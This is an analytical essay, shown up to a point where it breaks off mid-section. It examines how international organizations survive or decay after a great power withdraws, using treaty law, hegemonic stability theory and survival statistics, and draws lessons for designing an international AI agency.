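# How international institutions fare when a major power withdraws, and what this implies for an AI agency

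## What a withdrawal is and what an institution can lose by it

International institutions depend on their members' consent, which a member can withdraw. Great powers have done so many times. Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s, the Soviet Union and its allies walked out of several UN agencies around 1950, and the United States has twice left UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, with a third departure due on 31 December 2026. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by states of every size from formal international organizations between 1914 and 2022. The organization usually survives a member's exit.

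That record matters to anyone designing an institution for artificial intelligence. Could a central AI agency survive the withdrawal of one great power, and would a network of smaller bodies lose less?

A central agency would carry out most functions itself. It might set safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), inspect the data centres that house the computing power, or compute, used to train and run them, investigate accidents, and report breaches to its members. A networked arrangement would divide or duplicate these jobs, with one body writing technical standards, national institutes testing models and sharing results, a scientific panel assessing risks, and a group of chip-making states controlling exports. Existing AI bodies look more like the network. The advantage of a network is graceful degradation, meaning that losing one part removes only some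 of the function, but nobody is in charge of the whole.

### Ways of leaving

The most orderly way for a state to leave a treaty is to give written notice under an exit clause. Many treaties have one, and the notice is most often due six or twelve months ahead. *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes these notices as stylized texts of two or three paragraphs, usually without reasons. The main exception is arms control treaties, which require a state to give its reasons but generally let it judge whether they are good enough. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules for treaties between states. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. It stays bound until the notice period ends, and under Article 70 it remains responsible for its debts and past breaches after it leaves.

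A treaty between two states ends when one of them leaves, but a treaty among many normally continues. Under Article 55, it does not end even if the number of parties falls below the number required for it to enter into force. Drafters can provide otherwise, as in the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses if denunciations leave fewer than six parties. Helfer also cites the view that if a treaty needs a particular state's ratification to enter into force, that state's later withdrawal would presumably end it. If an AI treaty needed ratification by both the United States and China to enter into force, either might therefore be able to end it by withdrawing.

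Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that an exit clause in a charter serves as insurance, because a government that expects other members to outvote it will join only if it can leave. Among organizations founded between 1945 and 2014, they found exit clauses more often where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where every member has a veto. On this evidence, an AI agency with the power to overrule its members would probably have an exit clause, which strong members could use as easily as weak ones.

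The law is less clear when a treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may then leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The wording is vague because the drafters disagreed. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, would have let states leave the founding charters of international organizations but not disarmament treaties. The charter of an AI agency that also capped the training of dangerous models would arguably fit both categories.

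Past cases only partly settle whether a state may leave an institution whose treaty has no express withdrawal clause. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and Soviet bloc states left the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, all without such a clause. They soon came back, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the missing years. North Korea tried to quit the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Secretary-General held that it needed the consent of every other party, and by 2000 North Korea was filing reports again. The covenant is a treaty rather than an organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing for the political science site Good Authority, know of no organization that has refused to let a member go.

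States often disengage without giving formal notice of withdrawal. UN members owe assessed contributions, which are dues set by a formula, and donors add voluntary contributions, often earmarked, which they can stop at any time. Withholding dues is a breach, but the penalty is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its General Assembly vote once it owes two full years' dues, but Jain (2026), in *Sixty-Six at Once*, points out that the rule never affected the United States, even when the Reagan administration withheld dues in the 1980s. A government may also cut funding for work it values. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes reported limits on American money for two nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself had credited with directly advancing US national security.

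A state can also keep its seat but boycott meetings, as the Soviet Union did at the UN Security Council in 1950, or attend and obstruct, as the United States has done by blocking new judges for the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Or it can help negotiate a treaty and never ratify it. The French policy institute IDDRI notes that the United States is a party to neither the Convention on the Law of the Sea nor the Convention on Biological Diversity.

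The other members can also remove a state. They usually call this suspension, and there have been only a handful of permanent expulsions. Russia lost its place in the Council of Europe and the UN World Tourism Organization after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in Good Authority that economic power and alliances with regional powers make suspension significantly less likely. An AI agency should therefore worry more about a great power leaving than about having to remove one.

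### One memorandum, sixty-six bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing government departments to leave 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 UN entities "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from the UN entities broadly, as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law permits.

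No membership ended that day. Jean Galbraith explains in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the memorandum instructs the State Department and other agencies to pursue withdrawal but is not a formal act of withdrawal, and that most of the 66 are not organizations, conventions or treaties. In Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count six that meet political science's usual test for an international organization (at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat).

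| Kind of body | Example from the list | What "withdrawal" amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with an exit clause | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) | Written notice; legal obligations end a year later |
| Formal organization | International Lead and Zinc Study Group | Notice under the organization's own rules; membership ends |
| Informal forum | Global Counterterrorism Forum | No legal act; the state stops taking part |
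| Part of the UN itself | Department of Economic and Social Affairs | The state stops attending and giving voluntary money; UN dues continue |
| UN body without state members | UN University | No membership to end; only support can stop |

The climate convention shows the difference best. The memorandum lists it among the UN entities, but it is a treaty with its own exit clause, so the instruction to withdraw had no legal effect by itself. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and remains a party until the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the depositary's circular, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No such date applies to a UN department. The United States is still a member of the UN and still owes its regular dues, and Galbraith argues in a Verfassungsblog article that it should not be able to choose which offices those dues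 support. It may not pay them, however, since it is already far behind.

The break was smaller, in money and in the importance of the organizations involved, than the figure of 66 suggests. IDDRI estimates that the exits announced between January 2025 and January 2026 accounted for about 4% of US contributions to international organizations in 2023. The political scientist Brian Greenhill, interviewed in Clary's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* (2026), found it somewhat reassuring that the list left out the UN as a whole, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO. But the list was not final. In September the administration gave notice to leave GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which the memorandum had not mentioned. Only Russia and Belarus had left GRECO before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption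 panel in latest shift* (2026).

The list includes the climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Solar Alliance. These are separate bodies with overlapping concerns, yet one signature covered them all, which is a difficulty for people who favor networks of institutions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several backups fail together because they all depend on the same thing. Several AI bodies that relied on the same government could fail in the same way.

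### Five things an exit can remove

Money is the easiest loss to measure. IDDRI estimated that the American exit could cost the UNFCCC and the IPCC around 22% of their budgets. A large body can cut programmes or ask the remaining members for more money. Jain thinks the loss may threaten the survival of some small ones, such as the International Development Law Organization. An institution can also lose staff and technical know-how, which other members may find harder to replace than money.

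A withdrawal can also remove what the institution exists to govern, which the remaining members cannot replace with money. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 (it returned ten years later) and Japan announced its exit in 2018, both over a ban on commercial whaling. Each took its whaling fleet out of reach of the rules, and the commission could not make up for that with a larger budget. A state is indispensable on an issue when cooperation achieves little unless it covers something that state controls, such as weapons, emissions or computing power. The harm from an exit also depends on the kind of benefit the institution provides. Daßler and colleagues distinguish organizations that serve only their members, where an exit clause does not harm cooperation, from those that provide a public good such as global financial stability, where any exit reduces what everyone gets.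 Protection against a dangerous AI system looks like a public good, because a state that left would still enjoy much of it while adding to the danger.

An institution can lose information even when nobody breaks a rule. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, also listed in the January memorandum, consists of what governments choose to report about their imports and exports of major weapons. If the United States, the largest exporter, stops reporting, reports from the buyers will still cover some of its exports. An AI agency could not count on a similar substitute, because a training run inside a private data centre has no foreign buyer to report it.

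The loss of authority is harder to pin down. Helfer, quoted by Daßler and colleagues, writes that an exit may "discredit those entities in the eyes of other states". Jain adds that organizations draw part of their authority from the expectation that major powers will take part. But withdrawal may also help an institution. States that leave tend to be outliers, so those that stay may find it easier to agree, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a departure can clear the way for reforms the leaver had held up. These benefits would matter more to a body that needs agreement among its members than to one that needs access to the leaver's laboratories.

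Finally, other members may follow. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight more states left: Lithuania the same year, then New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and, in 2017, Slovakia. Such clusters can arise because one exit prompts others, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas warn that they can also arise when several governments share a grievance and would have left anyway. They find that most exits prompt no others, though departures by economically or politically powerful states make further ones more likely.

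Of the five losses, money and followers are the easiest to study because they leave the clearest public record. For an agency meant to inspect frontier AI, losing access to models and data centres, and losing information, would probably matter more.

### Death, decay and resilience

An institution dies when it stops operating. The Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance in the Middle East, died in 1979, after the Iranian revolution led to a series of withdrawals. Britain, its strongest member, was not among the states whose withdrawals ended it, so the effect of losing a member does not depend only on the member's size. An institution decays when it continues with fewer members, less money or less compliance. UNIDO, for example, still exists without the nine states that left between 2012 and 2017.

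A resilient institution keeps its members, its money and its members' compliance, and there are few clear examples. The Paris Agreement on climate change comes close on membership. The second American exit took effect on 27 January 2026, and Schonhardt (2026) noted in *So long, Paris* that no other country had ever quit. In November, negotiators were working on 165 agenda items at the annual climate conference in Antalya, according to the UNFCCC's *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation* (2026). However, a full agenda does not prove that governments are cutting emissions as they promised, and the shortfall in the secretariat's budget counts against calling the agreement resilient.

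Survival alone is a weak test of how an institution has fared, partly because a treaty can lose most of its parties and remain in force under Article 55. Offices and staff can also outlive their purpose. The political scientist Julia Gray has written about "zombie internationalism", which Good Authority summarizes as treaties and institutions remaining while countries act as if they didn't exist. The WTO still exists and the United States never left it, but its appeals body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because it has no new judges. An AI agency could likewise keep its headquarters and nearly all its members but no longer be able to monitor the models that mattered most.

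No great power has yet left an AI agency, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and each kind addresses a different part of the question. Theorists of cooperation ask whether an institution needs a dominant state, and when the other members would carry on without one. Statistical studies show how often organizations die after a withdrawal, but decay is harder to code than death, and there are few great-power exits to study. The United States had left only 18 organizations before 2026. In simulations and survey experiments, researchers can remove the large member and hold everything else fixed, but the setting is artificial. Case histories are better for tracing decay and seeing who replaced the money or the data, though the outcome in every case has several causes. Studies of overlapping institutions bear on whether a second body takes over what the first can no longer do. Measurements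 of where the leading models and computing power are located indicate how indispensable one state would be, but not how the others would respond.

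## Theories of whether institutions need a dominant state

Since the 1970s, political scientists have argued about whether international cooperation depends on a dominant state, or hegemon. Supporters of hegemonic stability theory think it does, because the hegemon pays for and polices arrangements that also benefit others, and these arrangements collapse without it. If they are right, an AI agency would probably not survive its strongest member's exit. Critics think members may keep an institution going because building a new one would be harder than maintaining it, or because a few middle-sized powers can do together what the hegemon did alone.

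### Why one state might pay for everyone

Hegemonic stability theory started as an explanation of the Great Depression. *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen, 1996) traces it to *The World in Depression*, a 1973 book in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy was unstable between the wars because no dominant power was both willing and able to stabilize it. There was no international lender of last resort, a government or institution that keeps lending in a panic when others have stopped. Britain was by then too weak to do the job, and the United States, which had the larger economy, made little effort to.

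The logic depends on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose an international body costs 100 a year to run and benefits ten states. The dominant state gains 120, three middle powers gain 45 each, and six small states gain 5 each. Together they gain 285, but nine of the ten would lose by paying for the body alone, and each would rather let others pay. The dominant state's own benefit exceeds the full cost, so it will pay the entire 100 even if the others contribute nothing, and still gain 20. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, credits this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that actors who are large relative to their group have more reason to provide a collective good themselves or organize its provision.

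If the dominant state leaves and stops paying, the theory in its simplest form predicts that the body will close. No remaining member gains as much as 100, so none will take over the bill.

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) attributed a wider set of motives to the dominant state. Krasner assumed that governments care about national income, economic growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each. A state that is much larger and more advanced than its partners benefits from openness. Its income rises, and it grows faster as long as it keeps its technological lead. Foreign shocks reach only a small part of its economy. It can also threaten to close its market, which would hurt its partners more than itself. It can offer market access to states that open up, and punish others by withholding aid or undercutting their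 exporters in other markets.

Robert Gilpin's 1981 version puts even more emphasis on power. Gilpin thought other states follow a dominant power partly because it supplies security and economic order, but mainly because it can enforce its will. He expected the cost of upholding such an order to rise faster than the dominant state's ability to pay.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the "benevolent" version, the dominant state provides something others want, and in the "coercive" version, it makes them cooperate. The distinction matters for an exit because an institution loses funding when a benevolent leader withdraws, but loses the threats that kept members cooperating when a coercive one does. If members followed an AI agency's rules mainly because one of them refused to sell advanced chips to violators, the others could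 replace that member's dues after it left and still have no way to enforce the rules.

Krasner checked the argument against the history of trade since 1820. He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. He measured dominance by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment. Three of his six periods fit the theory. Trade opened as Britain rose between 1820 and 1879, closed modestly from 1879 to 1900 as Britain's lead narrowed, and opened again under American leadership from 1945 to 1960. The other three do not fit well. Trade grew before the First World War although Britain was declining, closed between the wars although the United States had become the strongest economy, and stayed open after 1960 as the American lead shrank.

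Krasner concluded that governments change course late, usually after a catastrophe, because their earlier policies have strengthened domestic groups that resist any change. British exporters and the City of London, for example, kept defending open trade after Britain's position had weakened. Of the six periods, the one between the wars most resembles a withdrawal, because the leading economy had much of the means to lead and chose not to. However, Krasner was explaining how open trade was, and trade can shrink while the organizations that govern it survive, or change little when one of them closes.

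### Why members may keep what they could not have built

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepts that American dominance helped to create the post-war economic regimes but denies that they need it to survive. His argument begins with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a laundry would have to spend $20,000 to protect its washing from a paint factory's soot, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to do so, and both gain without government help. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and bargaining that takes no time or money. None of these conditions exists between governments, so they may fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Keohane thinks states value regimes because regimes partly supply these conditions.

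Regimes make bargaining easier. Once governments have a forum, a secretariat and some agreed principles, they can settle each new question with less effort than if they started afresh. A regime also helps them trade concessions. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, the same officials dealt with many tariffs at once, so a government could give way on one tariff if another government gave way on a different one.

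Keohane thinks information matters even more. A government that suspects the other side of hiding something will hesitate to sign an agreement, much as a buyer hesitates over a used car. Monitoring, neutral secretariats and routine contact between officials reduce that suspicion. An AI agency would exist largely to reduce it, since governments would want to know what was happening in one another's data centres before limiting their own.

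A regime also gives governments a standard by which to judge one another's behaviour, so a state that breaks the rules gets a bad reputation, and other governments become warier of making agreements with it. Keohane considers this more important than formal punishment, which burdens whoever carries it out. By the time he wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's retaliation clause only once, and ineffectively.

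A regime is therefore easier to keep than to create. Its founders have to overcome distrust and bargaining costs without its help, while later governments inherit something that already works. Keohane borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among firms, in which a group can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there, so a regime may survive in conditions under which nobody could have founded it. Keohane therefore expected a long lag between the decline of American dominance and any breakdown of the regimes. In 1984 he could point to monetary and trade organizations that had outlived that dominance, though he acknowledged that both regimes had weakened in the 1970s.

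On this argument, a great power's exit would damage an AI agency much more in its first year than after ten years. After ten years, the other members would still have trained inspectors, working procedures and a record of who had kept their promises. In the first year they would have almost none of these, and would face nearly the same problem as founding an agency.

Keohane thinks strong states are sometimes indispensable. When the purpose is to share research, he notes, weak states are keener to join than strong ones because they have much to gain and little to give, but "without the strong states, the enterprise as a whole will fail." The same could easily be true of a body for sharing safety research on frontier AI if most of its members had no frontier models.

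### When a smaller group can take over

Both versions of the theory assume that the remaining states cannot act together, which Snidal thought was probably false. Using simple formal models, he showed that the decline of a dominant state can even leave the group as a whole better off, with the gains distributed more fairly. The outcome then depends on the minimum sustaining group, or k-group, which is the smallest set of members who would still gain from keeping the institution going if everyone else stopped contributing.

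In the example of the ten states, the dominant state is a sustaining group of one. After it leaves, two middle powers are not enough, because together they gain only 90 and the institution costs 100. Three gain 135, which is enough. If they split the cost equally, each pays about 33 and comes out nearly 12 ahead. The simple version of hegemonic stability theory leaves out this possibility because it covers only whether any single state would pay.

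The result changes if the departure also makes the body less useful. Suppose it reduces each remaining member's benefit by 40%. Each middle power then gains 27 and each small state gains 3.

| | Before the exit | The leaver takes only its money | Its absence also cuts benefits by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the dominant state as a member | 120 | none | none |
| Gain to the three middle powers | 135 | 135 | 81 |
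| Gain to the six small states | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Gain to these nine together | 165 | 165 | 99 |
| Cost of the body | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smallest group that can carry it | The dominant state | The three middle powers | None |

Even if all nine contribute everything they gain, they fall short by 1. The leaver's money was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its relevance to the issue.

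Losing money therefore harms an institution differently from losing relevance. A subsidy of 1 or a 2% cut in costs would keep the less useful body open, but its members would still get 99 from it instead of 165. To restore the other 66, they would need access to whatever the departing state had taken out of reach.

Smaller losses of relevance also make the body harder to sustain. The three middle powers can sustain it alone until benefits have fallen by about 26%. Between about 26% and 39%, it can survive only if some of the small states, which have never contributed before, start to do so. At a loss of 30%, for example, the three middle powers gain 94.5 and need two small states to join them. A larger group has more states to persuade and more chances for one to hold out.

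Even when the leaver takes only its money, each middle power is tempted to hold out. If one refuses to pay, the other two could still rescue the body with the help of three small states, since the five would together gain 105. The one that refused would then gain its 45 without paying anything. If all three middle powers reason this way, the rescue may fail even though it would benefit each of them. The existence of a sustaining group shows only that a rescue is worthwhile, and its members still have to agree on who pays.

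Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can continue without a dominant state, but they called his defence of that claim ill-founded and offered another model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a small group of great powers may have enough resources and global interests to stabilize the world economy, but that they also need an institution to shape their behaviour and make collaboration possible.

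An institution can help in its own rescue because it usually still exists after an exit, and here Keohane's argument strengthens Snidal's. The three middle powers have a joint surplus of 35. Finding one another, building trust and negotiating a treaty from nothing might easily take more effort than that surplus is worth. A working secretariat with an agreed scale of dues could reduce the effort to well below that level.

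The example also suggests why a dominant state might leave. While it pays, its net gain is 20. If the body provides a public good and the dominant state expects the middle powers to step in, it can leave and still receive the full benefit of 120 without paying. So a dominant state may be tempted to stop funding a body that could easily survive its exit. The temptation is smaller if only members benefit, or if the body would collapse without that state.

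### How far the theories reach

Hegemony is harder to identify than these examples suggest. By Krasner's figures, Britain's share of world trade in 1880 was more than twice that of France, its nearest rival, but its economy was only about four-fifths the size of America's. Keohane's 1982 article cites research that was beginning to question whether Britain had been hegemonic in any meaningful sense. If scholars can choose their measure of dominance after they know the outcome, almost any history will fit the theory. The best reply is to choose the measure beforehand and base it on the resource the institution depends on. Krasner had some justification for stressing trade and investment, since he wanted to explain trade. For an AI agency, the equivalent would be computing power and frontier models, and a state could dominate those without dominating the world economy.

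Hegemonic stability theory is hard to test because history offers only two modern examples of economic hegemony, Britain and the United States, and much else changed between them. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) notes that governments handled war debts, reparations and tariffs better after the Second World War than after the First. It acknowledges that this might be due to American leadership, but also to the growth of economic knowledge. *Hegemonic Stability Theory and the 20th Century International Economy* (Prabhakar, 2010) argues that the theory explains neither the failure of the interwar order nor the success of the postwar one.

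Defenders of hegemonic stability theory can reply that they never claimed it holds without exception. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, say that an open and stable world economy is most likely when there is a single dominant state. The existence of a few periods that do not fit does not refute this claim about likelihood, but two hegemons are too few to establish it.

Keohane's evidence has a different bias, toward institutions that survived. He studied post-war regimes for money, trade and oil among rich market economies, and described their level of institutionalization as extremely high by historical standards. Regimes that collapsed early were less likely to attract such a study, so his cases may make institutions look more durable than they usually are. He derives persistence from the costs and incentives that governments face, not from the survival of these regimes,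 but a fair test still has to include institutions that died. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) include them when they apply the idea of the k-group to 532 organizations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*

For an AI agency, the most important doubt is whether Keohane's argument covers an abrupt exit at all. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that the debate arose when American dominance seemed to be fading. Keohane was asking what happens when a leading state slowly loses its lead, and perhaps some of its enthusiasm, but remains a member. A state that withdraws may be as strong as ever. In terms of Kindleberger's phrase "willing and able", it has lost the willingness, whereas a declining state mostly loses the ability.

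Some of Keohane's reasons why institutions persist apply better than others after an abrupt exit. The remaining members keep their forum and procedures, and building a replacement would still be expensive. They also keep what they know about one another, but they stop learning about the state that left, which may be the one they most need to watch. Reputation is the weakest protection because it restrains governments that want other states to sign agreements with them in future. The Trump administration, which ordered its departments out of 66 bodies in one day in January 2026, presumably puts a low value on such agreements. Williamson's model does not guarantee survival either. In that model, a group falls to the low level of cooperation only if its environment gets much worse, and the sudden loss of the largest member could be a large enough change to cause this.

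Keohane describes one abrupt shock, on 15 August 1971, when the United States unilaterally broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements it had done most to create. The International Monetary Fund survived, but the system of fixed exchange rates did not. This supports Keohane's argument about the survival of organizations, but it is only a partial test because the United States remained a member of the fund.

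The leaver may also turn hostile. Rey (2025), in *Prepare For The Global Euro*, uses Kindleberger's theory to interpret President Trump's tariff war, in which the dominant economy is itself the source of disruption. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, applies both sides of the old debate to American withdrawals, and observes that the Trump administration pressured the remaining participants in the Iran nuclear deal after leaving it. In the worked example, each middle power that takes over the bill has a net gain of less than 12, so a trade penalty of 12 on each would be enough to make them stop paying, unless the small states began to pay a share.

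Heinkelmann-Wild's theory combines the two sides. An exit deprives an institution of resources and legitimacy. The institution is more likely to recover if other powerful members are willing to lead, or if it has strong capacities and good standing of its own, and less likely if the departing state is indispensable on the issue. The institution's purpose also matters. States that only need a common convention have little reason to deceive one another about it, so they can manage with less monitoring and enforcement. An agency that limited the training of dangerous models would need monitoring and enforcement, and the state best able to provide them might also be the one with the most models to inspect.

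## Statistical studies of withdrawals and institutional survival

The theories disagree about whether an institution can outlast its strongest member's exit, and two sets of researchers have counted what happened when members left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organizations to see whether an exit makes an organization more likely to die. Heinkelmann-Wild looked only at American exits and examined whether the other states kept supporting the institution. Organizations seldom die soon after an exit. Decay is much more common, but estimates of its frequency depend heavily on how researchers define decay.

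### How a survival model works

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas follow 532 international organizations from 1909, when the first of them died, to 2014. They count an organization as dead if it falls below three members, goes ten years without a full meeting, or closes its secretariat, but not if it merges or hands over to a successor, as the GATT did. About a quarter of the organizations (136) died, an average of 0.7% per year.

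It would be misleading simply to compare organizations that lost a member with those that never did. An organization that lasts a century has far more time to lose members than one that closes after five years, so exits would seem to go with long life. The Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare patients' survival, avoids this problem. Each time an organization dies, the model compares it with all the others that were still alive at the same age, and checks whether a recent exit was more common among those that died. The equation is:

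yearly risk of death = baseline risk at that age × e^(coefficient × exit)

Here "exit" is 1 if a member announced its withdrawal in the previous year, and 0 if none did. An exit multiplies the risk by e raised to the power of the coefficient, which is called the hazard ratio. A coefficient of 0 leaves the risk unchanged, 0.69 doubles it and −0.69 halves it. The baseline risk can vary with age in any pattern, but the model assumes that an exit multiplies it by the same factor at every age. The model also adjusts for region, mandate, number of members and the two world wars.

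The table gives their main coefficients. The hazard ratios and 95% ranges follow from the coefficients and their standard errors.

| Exit announced in the previous year | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member leaving | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| By a founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| By an economically powerful member | −36.989 | practically 0 | not meaningful |

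### Exits by ordinary members and by founders

The paper takes the first row as evidence that an average exit does not endanger an organization. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is also very imprecise. The data are compatible with an exit more than halving an organization's risk of death or making it six times as high.

Their simple counts are more persuasive. Only 7% of the organizations that died had lost a member by withdrawal, so exits cannot be the usual cause of death. Most organizations have never had one. The 387 withdrawals they have counted since 1914 involved just 90 organizations, or 17% of the total, according to Good Authority.

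The evidence on several members leaving at once is fragile. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of the study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left. That effect is no longer significant in the published version, for which they measured exits a year before the possible death and dropped two very small organizations where losing members was the same thing as dying. One was the Central Treaty Organization, which had only Britain left in 1979. There are good reasons for leaving it out, but the main results therefore exclude the clearest case of death by withdrawal.

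A founder's exit is the only kind associated with a significantly higher risk of the organization dying. The coefficient of 1.664 implies about five times the usual risk, which would raise an average organization's chance of dying in the following year from 0.7% to about 3.7%. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that founders supply an organization's original vision and much of its legitimacy.

This estimate probably rests on very few deaths. The data include 74 exits by founders. At the usual rate, we would expect about 0.5 deaths within a year of those exits, and a rate five times as high would produce fewer than three. When the authors date exits by the year they took effect, usually a year after the announcement, the founder effect is no longer significant. They think the other members may have adapted by then.

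The article's examples also leave the direction of causation uncertain. Four founders left the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, in 1965 and 1974. Its members disagreed about its purpose and relations with France, and it died in 1985. The United States and Brazil, which the article counts as founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new agreement in 1982. New technology and tin from outside the council then pushed prices down, and it died in 1990. In both cases the founders may have left because the organization was already failing. Neither death can explain the coefficient, since each came at least eight years after the last founder left.

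### The finding that powerful leavers help

The coefficient of about −37 for economically powerful members implies an effect too large to be real, although its direction looks encouraging for an AI agency. Taken literally, it means that such a member's exit divides an organization's risk of death by more than a thousand trillion. A coefficient this extreme usually appears when an event never happens in one of the groups being compared. Here it suggests that no organization died in the year after an economically powerful member announced its exit.

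The software estimates the coefficient by finding the value that makes the observed deaths most likely. If no death ever followed a powerful member's exit, a coefficient of −5 fits the data better than −1, and −10 fits better still. There is no best value, so the software keeps going until the improvement is too small to register. The small standard error reported in the article for this coefficient, 0.288, therefore does not measure its precision. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are more explicit in the draft, which uses a narrower measure, exits by the leading power of each region. They found 39 years in which an organization suffered such an exit, and none of the organizations died in the same year. They give this as a reason for the strong estimate.

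Zero deaths might also be expected if these exits had no effect. The published study counts 100 withdrawals by powerful states. At 0.7% a year, 100 exits would be followed by 0.7 deaths on average, and by none about half the time. Even if a powerful member's exit tripled the risk, there would still be about a one in eight chance of no deaths. The data are therefore too sparse to show that these exits help or to rule out considerable harm.

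The one-year window also misses organizations that die more slowly. Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. Other members left too, money ran short, and the association died in 1997. In the main model it counts as having survived a powerful member's exit, because it still existed a year later. In all, 51 organizations lost a powerful member, and five of them eventually died. The article also reports tests of longer-term and cumulative effects, but describes the results only as "mostly similar". Whatever those tests show, the five deaths rule out the almost complete protection that the one-year estimate implies.

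A departing state counts as "powerful" if its economy is in the top fifth of the organization's members or among the three largest, so in a small regional body it can be a fairly poor country. Exits by the United States are closer to the case of an AI agency. The paper counts 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, none of which died. This is reassuring about survival, but 12 is a small number, and most of these bodies governed something that the other members could also supply.

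The United States or China would probably be both a founder and a powerful member of an AI agency. The study would then give two opposite predictions for that country's withdrawal, a fivefold risk and almost none, and neither is reliable enough to show which is right.

The authors explain the apparent benefit partly by the possibility that a powerful state may come back or that its exit may prompt reforms. In the 2024 study, 40% of all states that left an organization had returned to it, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at about half in 2026. In a further test, exits that ended in a return were associated with a lower risk of the organization dying, and permanent exits with a higher risk, though the second result was only borderline significant. But a state can only return to an organization that still exists, so part of this difference would appear even if returning did nothing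 for survival.

### What predicts death better

An organization's type predicts its survival better than a recent withdrawal does. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's model, technical and scientific bodies face about half the yearly risk of death that economic ones do. Security bodies face about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones, although that estimate is less certain. An AI body that wrote technical standards would resemble the technical group, while one that inspected data centres and limited training would have much in common with the security group.

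Their model builds on work by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that more than a third of international organizations have died. Her figure is higher than their figure of a quarter partly because she also counts mergers and successions as deaths. In her data, organizations that are small, young or have broad mandates are more likely to die, and many died because of world wars. A network of new AI bodies would include several small, young ones, so it would probably lose some of them. A single large agency might be less likely to die, but if it did, all of its functions would be lost at once. These studies treat each organization separately, so they do not show whether another body took over the work of one that died.

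Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014 and, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's summary, found that those with large secretariats were less likely to dissolve. Debre and Dijkstra attribute this to large staffs coping better with outside pressure. But successful organizations also hire more people, so large secretariats may partly be a result of success.

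An organization can survive a withdrawal and still suffer a serious loss. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which lost a quarter of its budget as a result. UNIDO cut staff and reorganized. Germany and the United Kingdom stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but the United States did not return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas class UNIDO as a reformed survivor, which is fair because they are studying whether organizations die.

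### Decay after American exits

In a 2021 working paper, Heinkelmann-Wild tries to measure such losses across 115 American exits between 1945 and 2020. The paper defines an exit broadly, to include complete funding cuts and treaties that the United States signed but never ratified. An institution counts as resilient if participation, commitment and activity all held steady or grew in the ten years after the exit compared with the ten years before. A decline in any of the three counts as decay.

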